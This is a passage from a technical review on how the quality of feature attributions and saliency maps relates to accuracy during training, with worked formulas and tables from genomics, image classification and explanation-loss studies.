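The formula for CAM partly supports this objection. The class score is the average of the map, so when the map is narrower, the score comes from fewer positions in the last layer. But each of those positions receives information from a large area of the image. The position over a bird's head may also carry information about its wings, so the map can narrow while the network still depends on the whole bird.

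An experiment could settle this by measuring, without an explainer, how much each checkpoint relies on the head and on the body. Covering the body alone isn't enough, because deletion tests misjudge redundant evidence. The Shapley value handles this with four versions of each image. If $v$ is the logit of the true species when only the listed parts of the bird are visible, the body's credit is

$$\phi_{\text{body}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{body})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{head, body})-v(\text{head})\big].$$

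Suppose the logit is 9 with the head and body both visible, 8 with only the head, 6 with only the body, and 0 with neither. Covering the body lowers the logit by only 1, but the body's Shapley credit is 3.5, or 39% of the full logit. The researcher would compare this percentage with the body's share of the saliency map at each checkpoint. If the map narrows, there are three main possibilities.

| Body's share of the credit, early to late | Body's share of the map, early to late | Interpretation |
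|---|---|---|
| High to low | High to low | The network stopped using the body, and the map followed |
| High throughout | High to low | The late map leaves out evidence that the network still uses |
| Low throughout | High to low | The early map highlighted a region that the network hardly used |

The fall in localisation would indicate worse explanations only in the second case. In the third, the checkpoint with the best localisation would have the less faithful maps.

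A researcher could construct the masks from CUB's marked positions for parts such as the beak and wings. As in any deletion test, the network should see similar masks during training, and covering background patches of the same size would serve as a control. For 1,000 validation images and 50 checkpoints, the four versions require 200,000 evaluations, which take less computation than the training run.

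## Can accuracy hold steady while attributions become noisier?

Attributions can also deteriorate by becoming noisy, with high scores scattered over features that hardly affect the prediction. This differs from a saliency map narrowing to a bird's head, which may still show what the network uses. Noise is a particular problem in genomics, where researchers use the scores of individual DNA letters to find the short patterns that control genes, and a false peak can lead to a wasted experiment. It is easy to construct examples in which accuracy stays the same while the noise grows, but most of the evidence comes from finished networks, so it is much harder to say how often this happens in the later epochs of real training.

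### Same predictions, different slopes

When a network overfits, it memorises even the errors and accidental details of its training examples, and its accuracy on new data usually falls. In benign overfitting, training performance keeps improving while test performance stays about the same, although the network now computes a more complicated function.

Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary an input falls, while a gradient depends on the slope at the input itself. Take two classifiers of a single number $x$, each of which answers "positive" when its output is above zero:

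$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=x+0.02\sin(100x).$$

The two outputs have the same sign at every $x$, so the classifiers always make the same prediction, and the outputs never differ by more than 0.02. But the slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, while the slope of $g$ is $1+2\cos(100x)$, which varies between −1 and 3. It is negative on a third of inputs, where the input gradient wrongly suggests that a larger $x$ makes the positive class less likely. In general, a ripple of height $a$ and frequency $k$ adds at most $a$ to the output (0.02 here), but up to $ak$ to the slope (2 here) and $ak^2$ to the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes (200 here).

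With many features, even a linear function can be accurate and have noisy attributions. Suppose a network's logit is a weighted sum of its input features. One informative feature is either 1 or −1 and has a weight of 1. Another 10,000 features are irrelevant, but each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 because the network fitted chance patterns in the training data. If the irrelevant features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their total contribution has a standard deviation of $0.01\times0.1\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$. That total would need to be ten standard deviations from zero to change an answer, so the network is almost never wrong. But the input gradient is the list of weights, and the irrelevant features account for 100/101, or about 99%, of the weights' total absolute value.

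Genomic networks usually receive each position in a DNA sequence as four numbers, a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. A network could contain the extra term $c\,(x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1)$, which is zero for every real sequence. This term would leave the predictions unchanged but shift the gradients for all four letters by $c$. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes such components as a source of noise in attribution maps. Subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position removes this shift.

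A noisy gradient correctly describes how $g$ responds to a tiny change in $x$, but it is a poor guide to how $g$ responds to larger changes. Integrated gradients is a better guide here because, with a baseline of 0, its attribution for $g$ is within 0.02 of its attribution for $f$.

Some overfitting would leave attributions intact. If a network fits a mislabelled training image with a spike so narrow that new images almost never fall inside it, the gradients on new images stay clean. Attributions become noisier when overfitting produces small ripples in the network's output around new inputs, or stray weights that affect the gradients there.

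### Curvature and the stability of gradients

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on how much a gradient can change when the input changes slightly. They use a one-layer model, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. For a nearby input $y$, the gradient therefore changes by

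$$\big|H'(w\cdot y)-H'(w\cdot x)\big|\,\|w\| .$$

The difference between the two slopes is at most the largest curvature of $H$ times the distance between $w\cdot y$ and $w\cdot x$, and that distance is at most $\|w\|\,\|y-x\|$. Together these give

$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\|\ \le\ \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|y-x\| .$$

Doubling the weights quadruples the limit on how unstable the gradient can be. The gradient also doubles, so it can become about twice as unstable relative to its size. This could happen late in training, when a classifier already gets the training examples right but can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights.

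For integrated gradients with a baseline $b$, the corresponding limit is

$$\Big(\sup_z|H'(z)|\,\|w\|+\tfrac12\sup_z|H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-b\|\Big)\|y-x\| .$$

Curvature matters here too, and its effect increases with the distance from the baseline. Accuracy appears in neither formula.

However, the one-layer model leaves out the kind of noise that does most harm to a saliency map. Its gradient is always a multiple of the same $w$, so every input gets the same pattern of pixels, only brighter or dimmer. Rescaling the maps to a common size would remove the instability altogether. In a deeper network the pattern itself can change. If $f$ has continuous second derivatives, a standard result in calculus gives

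$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\|\ \le\ \sup_z\|\nabla^2 f(z)\|\,\|y-x\| ,$$

where $z$ runs along the line from $x$ to $y$, and $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For the rippled function $g$, a step of 0.01 can change the slope by almost 2.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. If such a network is otherwise linear, it is made of linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The gradient's stability therefore depends on how many borders lie near an input and how large the jumps are. The formulas all give upper bounds on the gradient's instability, and the actual instability may be much smaller.

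### 327 networks with similar test performance

In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) tested whether good predictions are a sign of clean attributions. They generated 20,000 artificial DNA sequences, each with 200 random letters, and inserted motifs, which are short patterns that proteins bind to. The network had to recognise sequences with at least three motifs from a core set of five. The other sequences contained a broader mix of motifs. Because the researchers had inserted the motifs themselves, they knew which letters mattered.

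In one study, researchers trained 390 small convolutional networks to tell positive sequences from negative ones, varying the starting weights and the methods of limiting overfitting, such as adding noise to the inputs. They kept the 327 networks that reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.97 on the test set.

For each network they computed the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of its attributions. Let $a_i$ be the attribution at position $i$, $M$ the set of positions inside the inserted motifs, and $T$ the ten highest-scored positions outside them. Then

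$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}a_i}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\in T}a_i}.$$

Majdandzic and colleagues chose this strict standard because biologists look for motifs among the highest scores. At an SNR of 1, the average motif letter scores only as high as the ten highest-scoring false positives.

Test performance did not correlate with the SNR. The table gives averages for five of the 26 training set-ups.

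| Training method | Batch normalisation | First-layer function | AUROC | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to inputs | Yes | Exponential | 0.981 | 2.98 |
| Standard | Yes | Exponential | 0.974 | 2.45 |
| Noise added to inputs | No | ReLU | 0.982 | 0.94 |
| Standard | No | ReLU | 0.974 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial | No | ReLU | 0.973 | 0.47 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of activation function in the first layer. Half the set-ups used an exponential function and half used ReLU. Both groups had an average AUROC of 0.978, but the average SNR was 2.10 with the exponential and 0.99 with ReLU.

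The correlation between average AUROC and average SNR, recomputed from the published figures, is 0.06 across the 13 exponential set-ups and 0.71 across the 13 ReLU set-ups, so better predictors tended to have cleaner attributions only in the ReLU group. The lack of correlation over all 327 networks may partly result from pooling these two kinds of network, although each group has only 13 averages, which don't show the variation between individual networks.

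Majdandzic and colleagues suggest that benign overfitting may explain why good predictors can have noisy attributions. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they don't report how closely each network fitted its training data or how curved its function was. They also took each network's weights from the epoch with the best validation performance, which leaves out the later epochs, where overfitting should be worst. They reached similar conclusions with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which average gradients. Averaging should cancel the effect of very fine ripples in a network's function, so such ripples are probably not the whole cause of the noise.

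Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), who all also worked on the later paper, had earlier compared methods of limiting overfitting on artificial regulatory DNA in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*. They too found that better generalisation did not imply better saliency maps, but they saw no clear trade-off, and carefully tuned conventional methods did well on both. The two results are compatible, because if performance and clean attributions are unrelated, some networks will have both.

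### Consistency without known motifs

Nobody knows the correct attribution of every letter in real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues devised two measures that don't require this knowledge. They reason that a genuine motif recurs in many sequences, while noise falls on different letters in each one.

The k-mer measure takes the top tenth of positions in each attribution map and counts the six-letter words in the highlighted stretches. It then compares the frequency $p(w)$ of each word $w$ with its frequency $q(w)$ in all the test sequences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

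$$D=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)} .$$

If the network highlights letters at random, the two sets of frequencies are nearly equal and $D$ is close to zero. If all words are equally common in the data and the network highlights only a quarter of them, each equally often, $D$ is $\log 4\approx1.39$.

The second measure, k-attr-mean, uses the attributions themselves. For each position, it averages each letter's score over a window of three positions. The four letters' scores sum to zero after the correction for DNA gradients, so the four averages describe a point in three-dimensional space. Similar motifs produce points in similar directions from the origin. The measure keeps the top tenth of positions, records how densely their points fill each direction, and computes the divergence between this density and a blurred copy of it, which is high when the points form tight clusters.

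Neither measure changes when all the attributions double, so both avoid one of the main problems in comparing checkpoints. To be useful, they would also have to track attribution quality within a single network design. The next table gives their correlations with the SNR, again recomputed from the averages.

| Training set-ups | k-mer and SNR | k-attr-mean and SNR |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
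| 13 with exponential first layer | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 13 with ReLU first layer | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Across all the set-ups, k-attr-mean looks much better, but mainly because it separates exponential networks from ReLU ones. Among the ReLU networks, it hardly tracks the SNR. The k-mer measure does track it, though not much better than the AUROC (0.71). The first-layer function doesn't change during a training run, so anyone comparing checkpoints would first have to find out which measure works for their design.

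Majdandzic and colleagues also applied both measures to 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins) in 15 human cell lines, using 3,968 saliency maps for one cell line. The best predictor, a ResidualBind network, had a correlation of 0.686 between predicted and measured accessibility but a k-attr-mean of only 0.257. The most consistent network, a version of Basenji, had a correlation of 0.557 and a k-attr-mean of 0.613.

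Comparing networks of different designs can suggest a trade-off between accuracy and attribution consistency that is absent within each design. Among the 18 networks trained on measured accessibility rather than yes-or-no labels, predictive performance and the consistency of attribution maps (k-attr-mean) correlate at −0.77. Within that group, the correlation is +0.76 for the eight ResidualBind networks and +0.20 for the eight plain convolutional networks. The overall correlation is negative because the ResidualBind networks predicted better but had less consistent maps than the plain ones. A training run stays within one design, so the within-design correlations are more relevant to it.

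High consistency doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. A network that relied on a recurring laboratory artefact would highlight it consistently. Majdandzic and colleagues note that a network can score higher on consistency by learning a few motifs well than by learning many, and that a motif whose effect depends on its surroundings may look inconsistent. On the chromatin data, they could check the measures only by looking at examples.

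Attributions can miss a motif for reasons other than overfitting. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) applied five explainers to three fully trained genomic networks. The average rank correlation between explainers' scores was below 0.4 for every pair, so attributions may look noisy with one explainer and clean with another. The highlighted region typically covered more than half of the known binding site for the protein CTCF, which has a long and distinct motif, but mostly missed the site for SP1 and TBP. These last two proteins bind in stretches of DNA with an unusual mix of letters, and Zhou, Huang and Li suggest that this background confuses the explanations. But the networks may recognise the stretches by their mix of letters, in which case attributions that miss the motif could still be faithful.

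### Evidence from single training runs

There is little evidence that attributions become noisier within a training run while accuracy holds steady. The genomic studies by Majdandzic and colleagues and by Zhou, Huang and Li compare finished networks. Nagai and colleagues repeat the warning that benign overfitting can make gradient attributions unstable, but their review adds no new measurements, and one of the two papers it cites for this is by Majdandzic and colleagues. The obvious experiment would be to train one network on the artificial DNA and plot its training AUROC, test AUROC and SNR after every epoch, but none of these studies did that.

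Several papers show that slopes become steeper during training. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope anywhere. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) estimates it over the course of training for networks of many sizes. The estimate never fell from one epoch to the next, while test error fell quickly at first and, in some networks, later rose and fell again. The steepest slopes appeared after long training in networks just large enough to fit all their training data. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) derives an upper limit on the constant that grows in proportion to the number of training steps if the step size is fixed and the loss gradients stay bounded. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) says that researchers still don't fully understand how the constant changes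 during training.

Training changes both the size and the pattern of input gradients. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) finds that they are at least ten times larger after training than before, and that their values before and after are uncorrelated. Larger gradients are not necessarily noisier, since the increase may only reflect larger logits. Because the values are uncorrelated, any noise in a trained network's gradients is unlikely to be left over from its random starting weights.

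The most direct evidence comes from Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, who followed gradients through training on handwritten digits. Realistic digits make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. At a given image $x$, only a few directions of change, such as slanting a stroke, keep the image realistic. These directions form the tangent space $\mathcal T_x$. The researchers measured how much of an attribution $E$ lies in it:

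$$\frac{\|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal T_x}E\|}{\|E\|} .$$

Each image was generated from a code of ten numbers, so the tangent space could be computed exactly. Each image had 1,024 pixels, so a random attribution would score about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$.

The score is the length of the gradient's component in realistic directions divided by the gradient's total length. At the start of training, the gradients scored no better than random. The score rose quickly in the early steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, though adversarial training prevented the decline. A standard network classified over 99% of the test digits correctly, but its gradients scored only 0.31, which means that about 10% of their squared length lay in realistic directions.

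Benign overfitting would produce this pattern, although the images here were simple and generated. The score measures an attribution's structure, not its faithfulness, so an explainer that ignored the network and returned a random vector from the tangent space would score 1. The score is somewhat related to what people see. In 600 comparisons of two attributions for the same digit, participants chose the higher-scoring one as more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

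Bordt and colleagues also prove that perfect test accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score. They construct data along a curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate for about half its length and at right angles to it for the rest. The label and the classifier's prediction both depend only on the sign of the first coordinate. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space for nearly half the inputs and entirely outside it for nearly all the others. But the gradient always points along the only coordinate the classifier uses, which is arguably the correct explanation at every input, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are noisy.

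In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how the features a network marks as important vary between epochs. They gave each feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that resembles it statistically but has no connection to the outcome, and selected a feature only if its importance sufficiently exceeded its knockoff's. Their simulated data had 500 features, 25 of them relevant. They selected 52.7% of the relevant features using the network with the lowest validation loss, and 61.5% using the best of 90,000 combinations of epoch and training settings.

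Part of this gap comes from using the answer to choose the best combination, and part comes from settings other than the epoch. Averaging the importance scores of the 500 networks with the lowest loss raised the share to 55.9%, and averaging the scores of 500 networks chosen for their statistical influence raised it to 60.0%. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks, so each network's scores probably contained some noise. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that computing importance from a combined model gives smaller errors than averaging the scores of separate models. It combines models with different starting weights or training samples, not different epochs of one run.

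When Gyawali and colleagues trained networks on data from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, networks with almost the same validation loss selected very different numbers of proteins. They reported that this number jumped up and down between epochs while the loss decreased smoothly, but the loss curve was smooth because they had sorted the results by loss. Their plot therefore doesn't show that selection got worse as training went on.

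Dourado Filho, da Silva Neto and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Segmentation through Prototype-Guidance for Multi-Label Plant Species Identification*, saw maps get worse within a training run. They trained a transformer whose attention scores were supposed to pick out plants in photographs of vegetation. Until about epoch 15, the scores were high on plants and low on the background. This pattern then began to reverse as the loss converged, so they kept checkpoints from epochs 10 and 15. They judged the maps by eye, and they trained the network to reproduce a table of average features for 7,806 species, not to name plants. That table appears to be the same for every photograph. If so, the network could lower its loss by memorising the table and ignoring the plants, and the maps would then deteriorate for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers. *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional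 Neural Networks* (2024) also follows maps through training as the gap between training and test performance widens, but it reports that they become narrower, not noisier.

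## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained for better explanations?

Researchers can train a network to have good explanations instead of waiting for a checkpoint that has them. They usually do this by adding a penalty for poor explanations to the loss function. Published studies report drops in accuracy ranging from zero to almost 30 percentage points, and most of the methods improve some measures of explanation quality but not others.

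### Adding an explanation loss

The general form is

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{expl}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{expl}}$ is high when explanations are poor, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the explanation loss. Let $g_{\text{pred}}$ and $g_{\text{expl}}$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the network's weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the prediction loss by about

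$$-\eta\big(\|g_{\text{pred}}\|^2+\lambda\,g_{\text{pred}}\cdot g_{\text{expl}}\big).$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers both losses. If they conflict, the product is negative, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the prediction loss rise. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, warn that the two gradients can cancel each other, so that the network hardly learns. By the same formula, a penalty should do more damage late in training, because $g_{\text{pred}}$ is then small and even a mild conflict outweighs it.

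Some explanation losses reward agreement with human annotation. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the region an expert has marked and 0 elsewhere, and let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the logits of two classes. GradMask, one of the penalties tested by Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, is

$$L_{\text{expl}}=\Big\|(1-m)\odot\frac{\partial|z_0-z_1|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2 .$$

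It is zero when the gradient is zero everywhere outside the marked region.

Other methods need no annotation and make the network respond more smoothly to its input. Jacobian regularisation penalises the size of the logits' gradients with respect to the input. Adversarial training instead replaces each training image with a copy altered slightly to raise the prediction loss as much as possible, so the network learns to ignore small changes. Researchers can also replace the usual prediction loss with another objective, such as contrastive learning, or remove some of the network's weights.

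Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared across studies, because the explanation losses have different scales. Moshe and colleagues used a weight of 100 for their own penalty and 0.8 for Jacobian regularisation, and the same kind of network ended at 90% accuracy with either.

### Sensitivity regularisation over 80 epochs

The clearest record of the trade-off over epochs comes from Moshe and colleagues, who penalise neurons for reacting to random noise. For each image they generate five noisy copies at a fixed distance $\epsilon$ and measure $D_{ij}$, the average absolute change in the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $i$. Their definition divides this change by the neuron's average activation and later multiplies by it again, so the penalty simplifies to

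$$\mathrm{NsLoss}=\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j\frac{D_{ij}}{\epsilon},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of neurons in layer $i$.

Moshe and colleagues started with a small residual network, PreResNet10, that already classified 96.8% of the test images in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained it for 80 more epochs with $\lambda=60$ and tracked the quality of its integrated-gradients maps. Max-sensitivity fell quickly from the first epoch. Faithfulness and sparseness (how concentrated the attribution is on a few pixels) improved moderately throughout, while accuracy gradually dropped. They therefore advise monitoring the run and stopping at a "sweet spot" between explanation quality and accuracy.

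They also trained the network for ten epochs at each of five weights. The first row of the table shows the network before this extra training.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | −0.22 | 0.59 | 0.0233 |
| 60 | 93 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.0012 |
| 200 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.0008 |
| 500 | 86 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |
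| 1,000 | 78 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.0003 |

As the weight grows, each gain in faithfulness comes with a larger loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 60 to 200 increased faithfulness by 0.23 and lowered accuracy by three points, while raising it from 200 to 1,000 added only 0.07 and lowered accuracy by twelve. Training longer with a small weight worked better than training briefly with a large one. Training for 80 epochs with a weight of 100 gave a faithfulness of 0.46 at 90% accuracy, about the same faithfulness as the last row of the table but with 12 points more accuracy.

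To choose the weight, Moshe and colleagues start from a value that makes the penalty about as large as the prediction loss of a network that guesses. They train for one epoch and reduce the weight if the prediction loss rises to the level of guessing. This rules out disastrous weights, but a weight that passes the test can still lower accuracy by several points.

The fall in sensitivity may be partly an effect of scale. Because the division by average activation cancels out, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations. Shrinking them also lowers max-sensitivity, unless the researchers rescale the attributions. It wouldn't improve the faithfulness measure, which is a correlation between a pixel's attribution and the effect of removing that pixel.

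Faithfulness improved much less on a second network, VGG19. After 120 epochs with a weight of 9.5, it rose only from −0.18 to −0.08, and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 93.1%. A negative value means that pixels with higher attributions tended to matter less, so these maps were still poor.

### Training on radiologists' boxes

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained networks on chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of seven conditions, such as an enlarged heart. For each condition, a DenseNet-121 learned to tell affected patients from others over 60 epochs. The explanation loss was the share of the highest-valued half of Grad-CAM pixels that lay outside the boxes. They trained 224 models, covering seven versions of this loss, an ordinary baseline and four weights from 0.25 to 1.

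The loss of accuracy was small. In the paper's example run, for fluid around the lungs, peak validation accuracy was about 1% lower than with ordinary training. Across all conditions, median test accuracy stayed about the same as the penalty's weight increased, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out, so the stronger penalty reduced some models' accuracy.

As the weight increased, a larger share of the maps' total attribution was inside the boxes. But the share of top-half pixels inside the boxes decreased, and so did coverage, the proportion of boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels belonged to the top half. Ordinary training had fairly high coverage because its maps were so diffuse that they touched most boxes.

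Surprisingly, the share of top-half pixels inside the boxes fell. The explanation loss is exactly one minus this share, so a stronger penalty increased that loss on test images. The networks may not have been trained on exactly the published formula. It turns the map into ones and zeros before counting pixels, so a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the loss, and the gradient is zero. For the penalty to have any effect, the program must have used a smoother version. If that version kept the pixels' original values, the network could lower the loss by concentrating its attribution on a few strong pixels inside the boxes. The rest of the top half would then be faint pixels that could lie anywhere.

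Faruqui and Dubey also report that computing Grad-CAM from the difference between the two logits gave more precise maps than using the difference between the two probabilities. Mathematically, the choice should hardly matter. With two classes,

$$p_1-p_0=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{z_1-z_0}{2}\Big),$$

so the gradient of the probability difference is always a positive multiple of the gradient of the logit difference. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 removes the multiple. The difference they found may therefore come from chance variation between runs, or from rounding errors when the probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

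### Adversarial training and smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues' curvature analysis suggests that smoother networks should have more stable gradients. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the activation grids after an early layer. The table gives their results for the input gradient on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette. Faithfulness is a ROAD score, and higher is better. Output instability is the change in the explanation relative to the change in the logits, and lower is better.

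| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and blurred | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
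| CIFAR-10, adversarial and blurred | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and blurred | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to noise added to the image. It also increased output instability, which blurring only partly reversed. Accuracy fell by about ten points on the first two datasets. On ImageNette, the combined method lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, while sparsity improved by 0.03 and faithfulness by 0.06.

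Output instability may have risen without the explanations changing more. The score divides the change in the explanation map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training makes the logits less responsive to changes in the image. If a small change to an image alters the map half as much as before but the logits only a quarter as much, output instability doubles.

Clearer maps can increase people's trust in a less accurate network. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network each map came from. When asked whether the map made them trust the classification, the students gave ordinary networks an average of 2.02 out of 5 and adversarially trained, blurred networks 3.14. The adversarially trained, blurred networks were about ten points less accurate.

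### Contrastive learning and pruning

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, replaced the usual prediction loss altogether. In supervised contrastive learning, the network turns each image into a vector $h_i$. Training pulls the vectors of images from the same class together and pushes the others apart. The loss for image $i$ is

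$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(h_i\cdot h_a/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other images in the same class and $\tau$ is a constant. The researchers then freeze the network and train a simple linear classifier on top of it. They also tested triplet loss, which compares each image with one image from its own class and one from another. They trained five networks with each loss on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

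Supervised contrastive learning lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.2% to 85.9% on the ImageNet subset. On the ImageNet subset, Grad-CAM maps improved on a deletion test (0.17 to 0.10, lower is better) and became more compact and more stable under small input changes (0.38 to 0.61, higher is better). But the maps for two different classes in the same image became more alike (0.20 to 0.34), so they were less useful for showing why the network had chosen one class over another. Triplet loss lowered accuracy further, to 82.6% on the ImageNet subset, and made the deletion score slightly worse.

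Arrighi and colleagues point out that the better deletion scores may not mean better explanations. Contrastive networks tend to handle unusual images better, so the deletion test may work more reliably on these networks. Other training differences could also have contributed to the scores. The contrastive networks were trained on more strongly altered images and, on CIFAR-10, for 500 epochs, compared with 200 for the ordinary networks.

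Triplet loss very likely made the maps agree less with object outlines, while supervised contrastive learning made little difference. The paper calls these results inconclusive because of high variance, but the evidence is probably clearer than that. One measure checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies on the object. Ordinary training scored 0.84 ± 0.37, supervised contrastive learning 0.85 ± 0.36 and triplet loss 0.67 ± 0.47. These spreads match the variation between individual images for a yes-or-no score, since $\sqrt{0.84\times0.16}\approx0.37$. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller, about 0.01 for 1,000 images.

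Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) removed 10–20% of the weights in VGG-16 traffic-sign classifiers. On American signs, accuracy fell from 97.6% to about 95% when they pruned a trained network and then fine-tuned it, and to 91–95% when they pruned before training. On German signs, two of the three pruning methods reached 99.9% when followed by fine-tuning, compared with 99.2% for the unpruned network. But the same table in the paper also lists an unpruned network at 99.9%, so pruning may not have raised accuracy.

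On the American signs, when Suwal and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels, accuracy fell faster for most pruned networks than for unpruned ones. They take this as a sign of greater faithfulness. On the German signs, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. The measured sparsity of the maps hardly changed in most cases and got worse in some, although the researchers thought the maps looked clearer. The faster fall in accuracy could also mean that pruned networks lose more accuracy when any pixels are missing. Testing the same networks on images with random pixels removed would help to tell these explanations apart.

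### Why do some studies find no cost?

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, report better explanations with no loss of accuracy. At each step they mask the features with the smallest gradients, giving an altered input $\tilde x$, and penalise any change in the predicted probabilities:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big).$$

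All experiments used $\lambda=1$. With the input gradient as explainer, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.200 to 0.240. The gains on two other text tasks were smaller (0.007 to 0.008 and 0.117 to 0.126). With transformers on artificial time series, most explainers found the planted features less precisely than before. The method also slowed training, with an epoch on CIFAR-10 taking 75 seconds instead of 24.

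Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, also found accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. Their explanations are small sets of training examples. A second model predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to these examples, and the loss penalises differences between this model's predictions and the network's. They define faithfulness as the share of test cases in which the two models choose the same class. This differs from the faithfulness of an attribution and is probably easier to improve, because the two models can agree regardless of which features the network relies on.

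The choice of measure therefore explains some of the disagreement between studies, and it also matters within a single study. In the experiments by Moshe and colleagues, the lowest weight cut max-sensitivity by 93% and lowered accuracy by about four points, but gave only about half of the total gain in faithfulness.

The strength of the penalty matters when everything else stays the same. Each increase in its weight lowered accuracy in Moshe and colleagues' comparison, and when Suwal and colleagues made the image changes in adversarial training ten times larger, accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. But strength doesn't explain the differences between studies. On ImageNette, Bhusal and colleagues allowed adversarial changes of up to 1/255 of the pixel range and lost 25.5 points of accuracy, while Moshe and colleagues allowed changes four times as large on VGG19 and lost only 2.1 points. The networks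 and training recipes must account for much of this gap.

The starting model probably matters too. Moshe and colleagues started with a network that was already close to its best accuracy, so its accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. But explanations can make a network more accurate when it has too few examples to learn the right rule. Tao and Shokri show this with drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones. The explanation for each drawing marks a corner or curve of the head.

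The method alternates between two steps to keep their gradients from conflicting. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The other adjusts only an extra layer, so that the features of the full image resemble those of the image with everything outside the marked area hidden. The table shows accuracy on plain triangles and circles, averaged over 30 networks trained on the animals.

| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Alternating method |
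|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.606 | 0.813 |
| 500 | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.890 |
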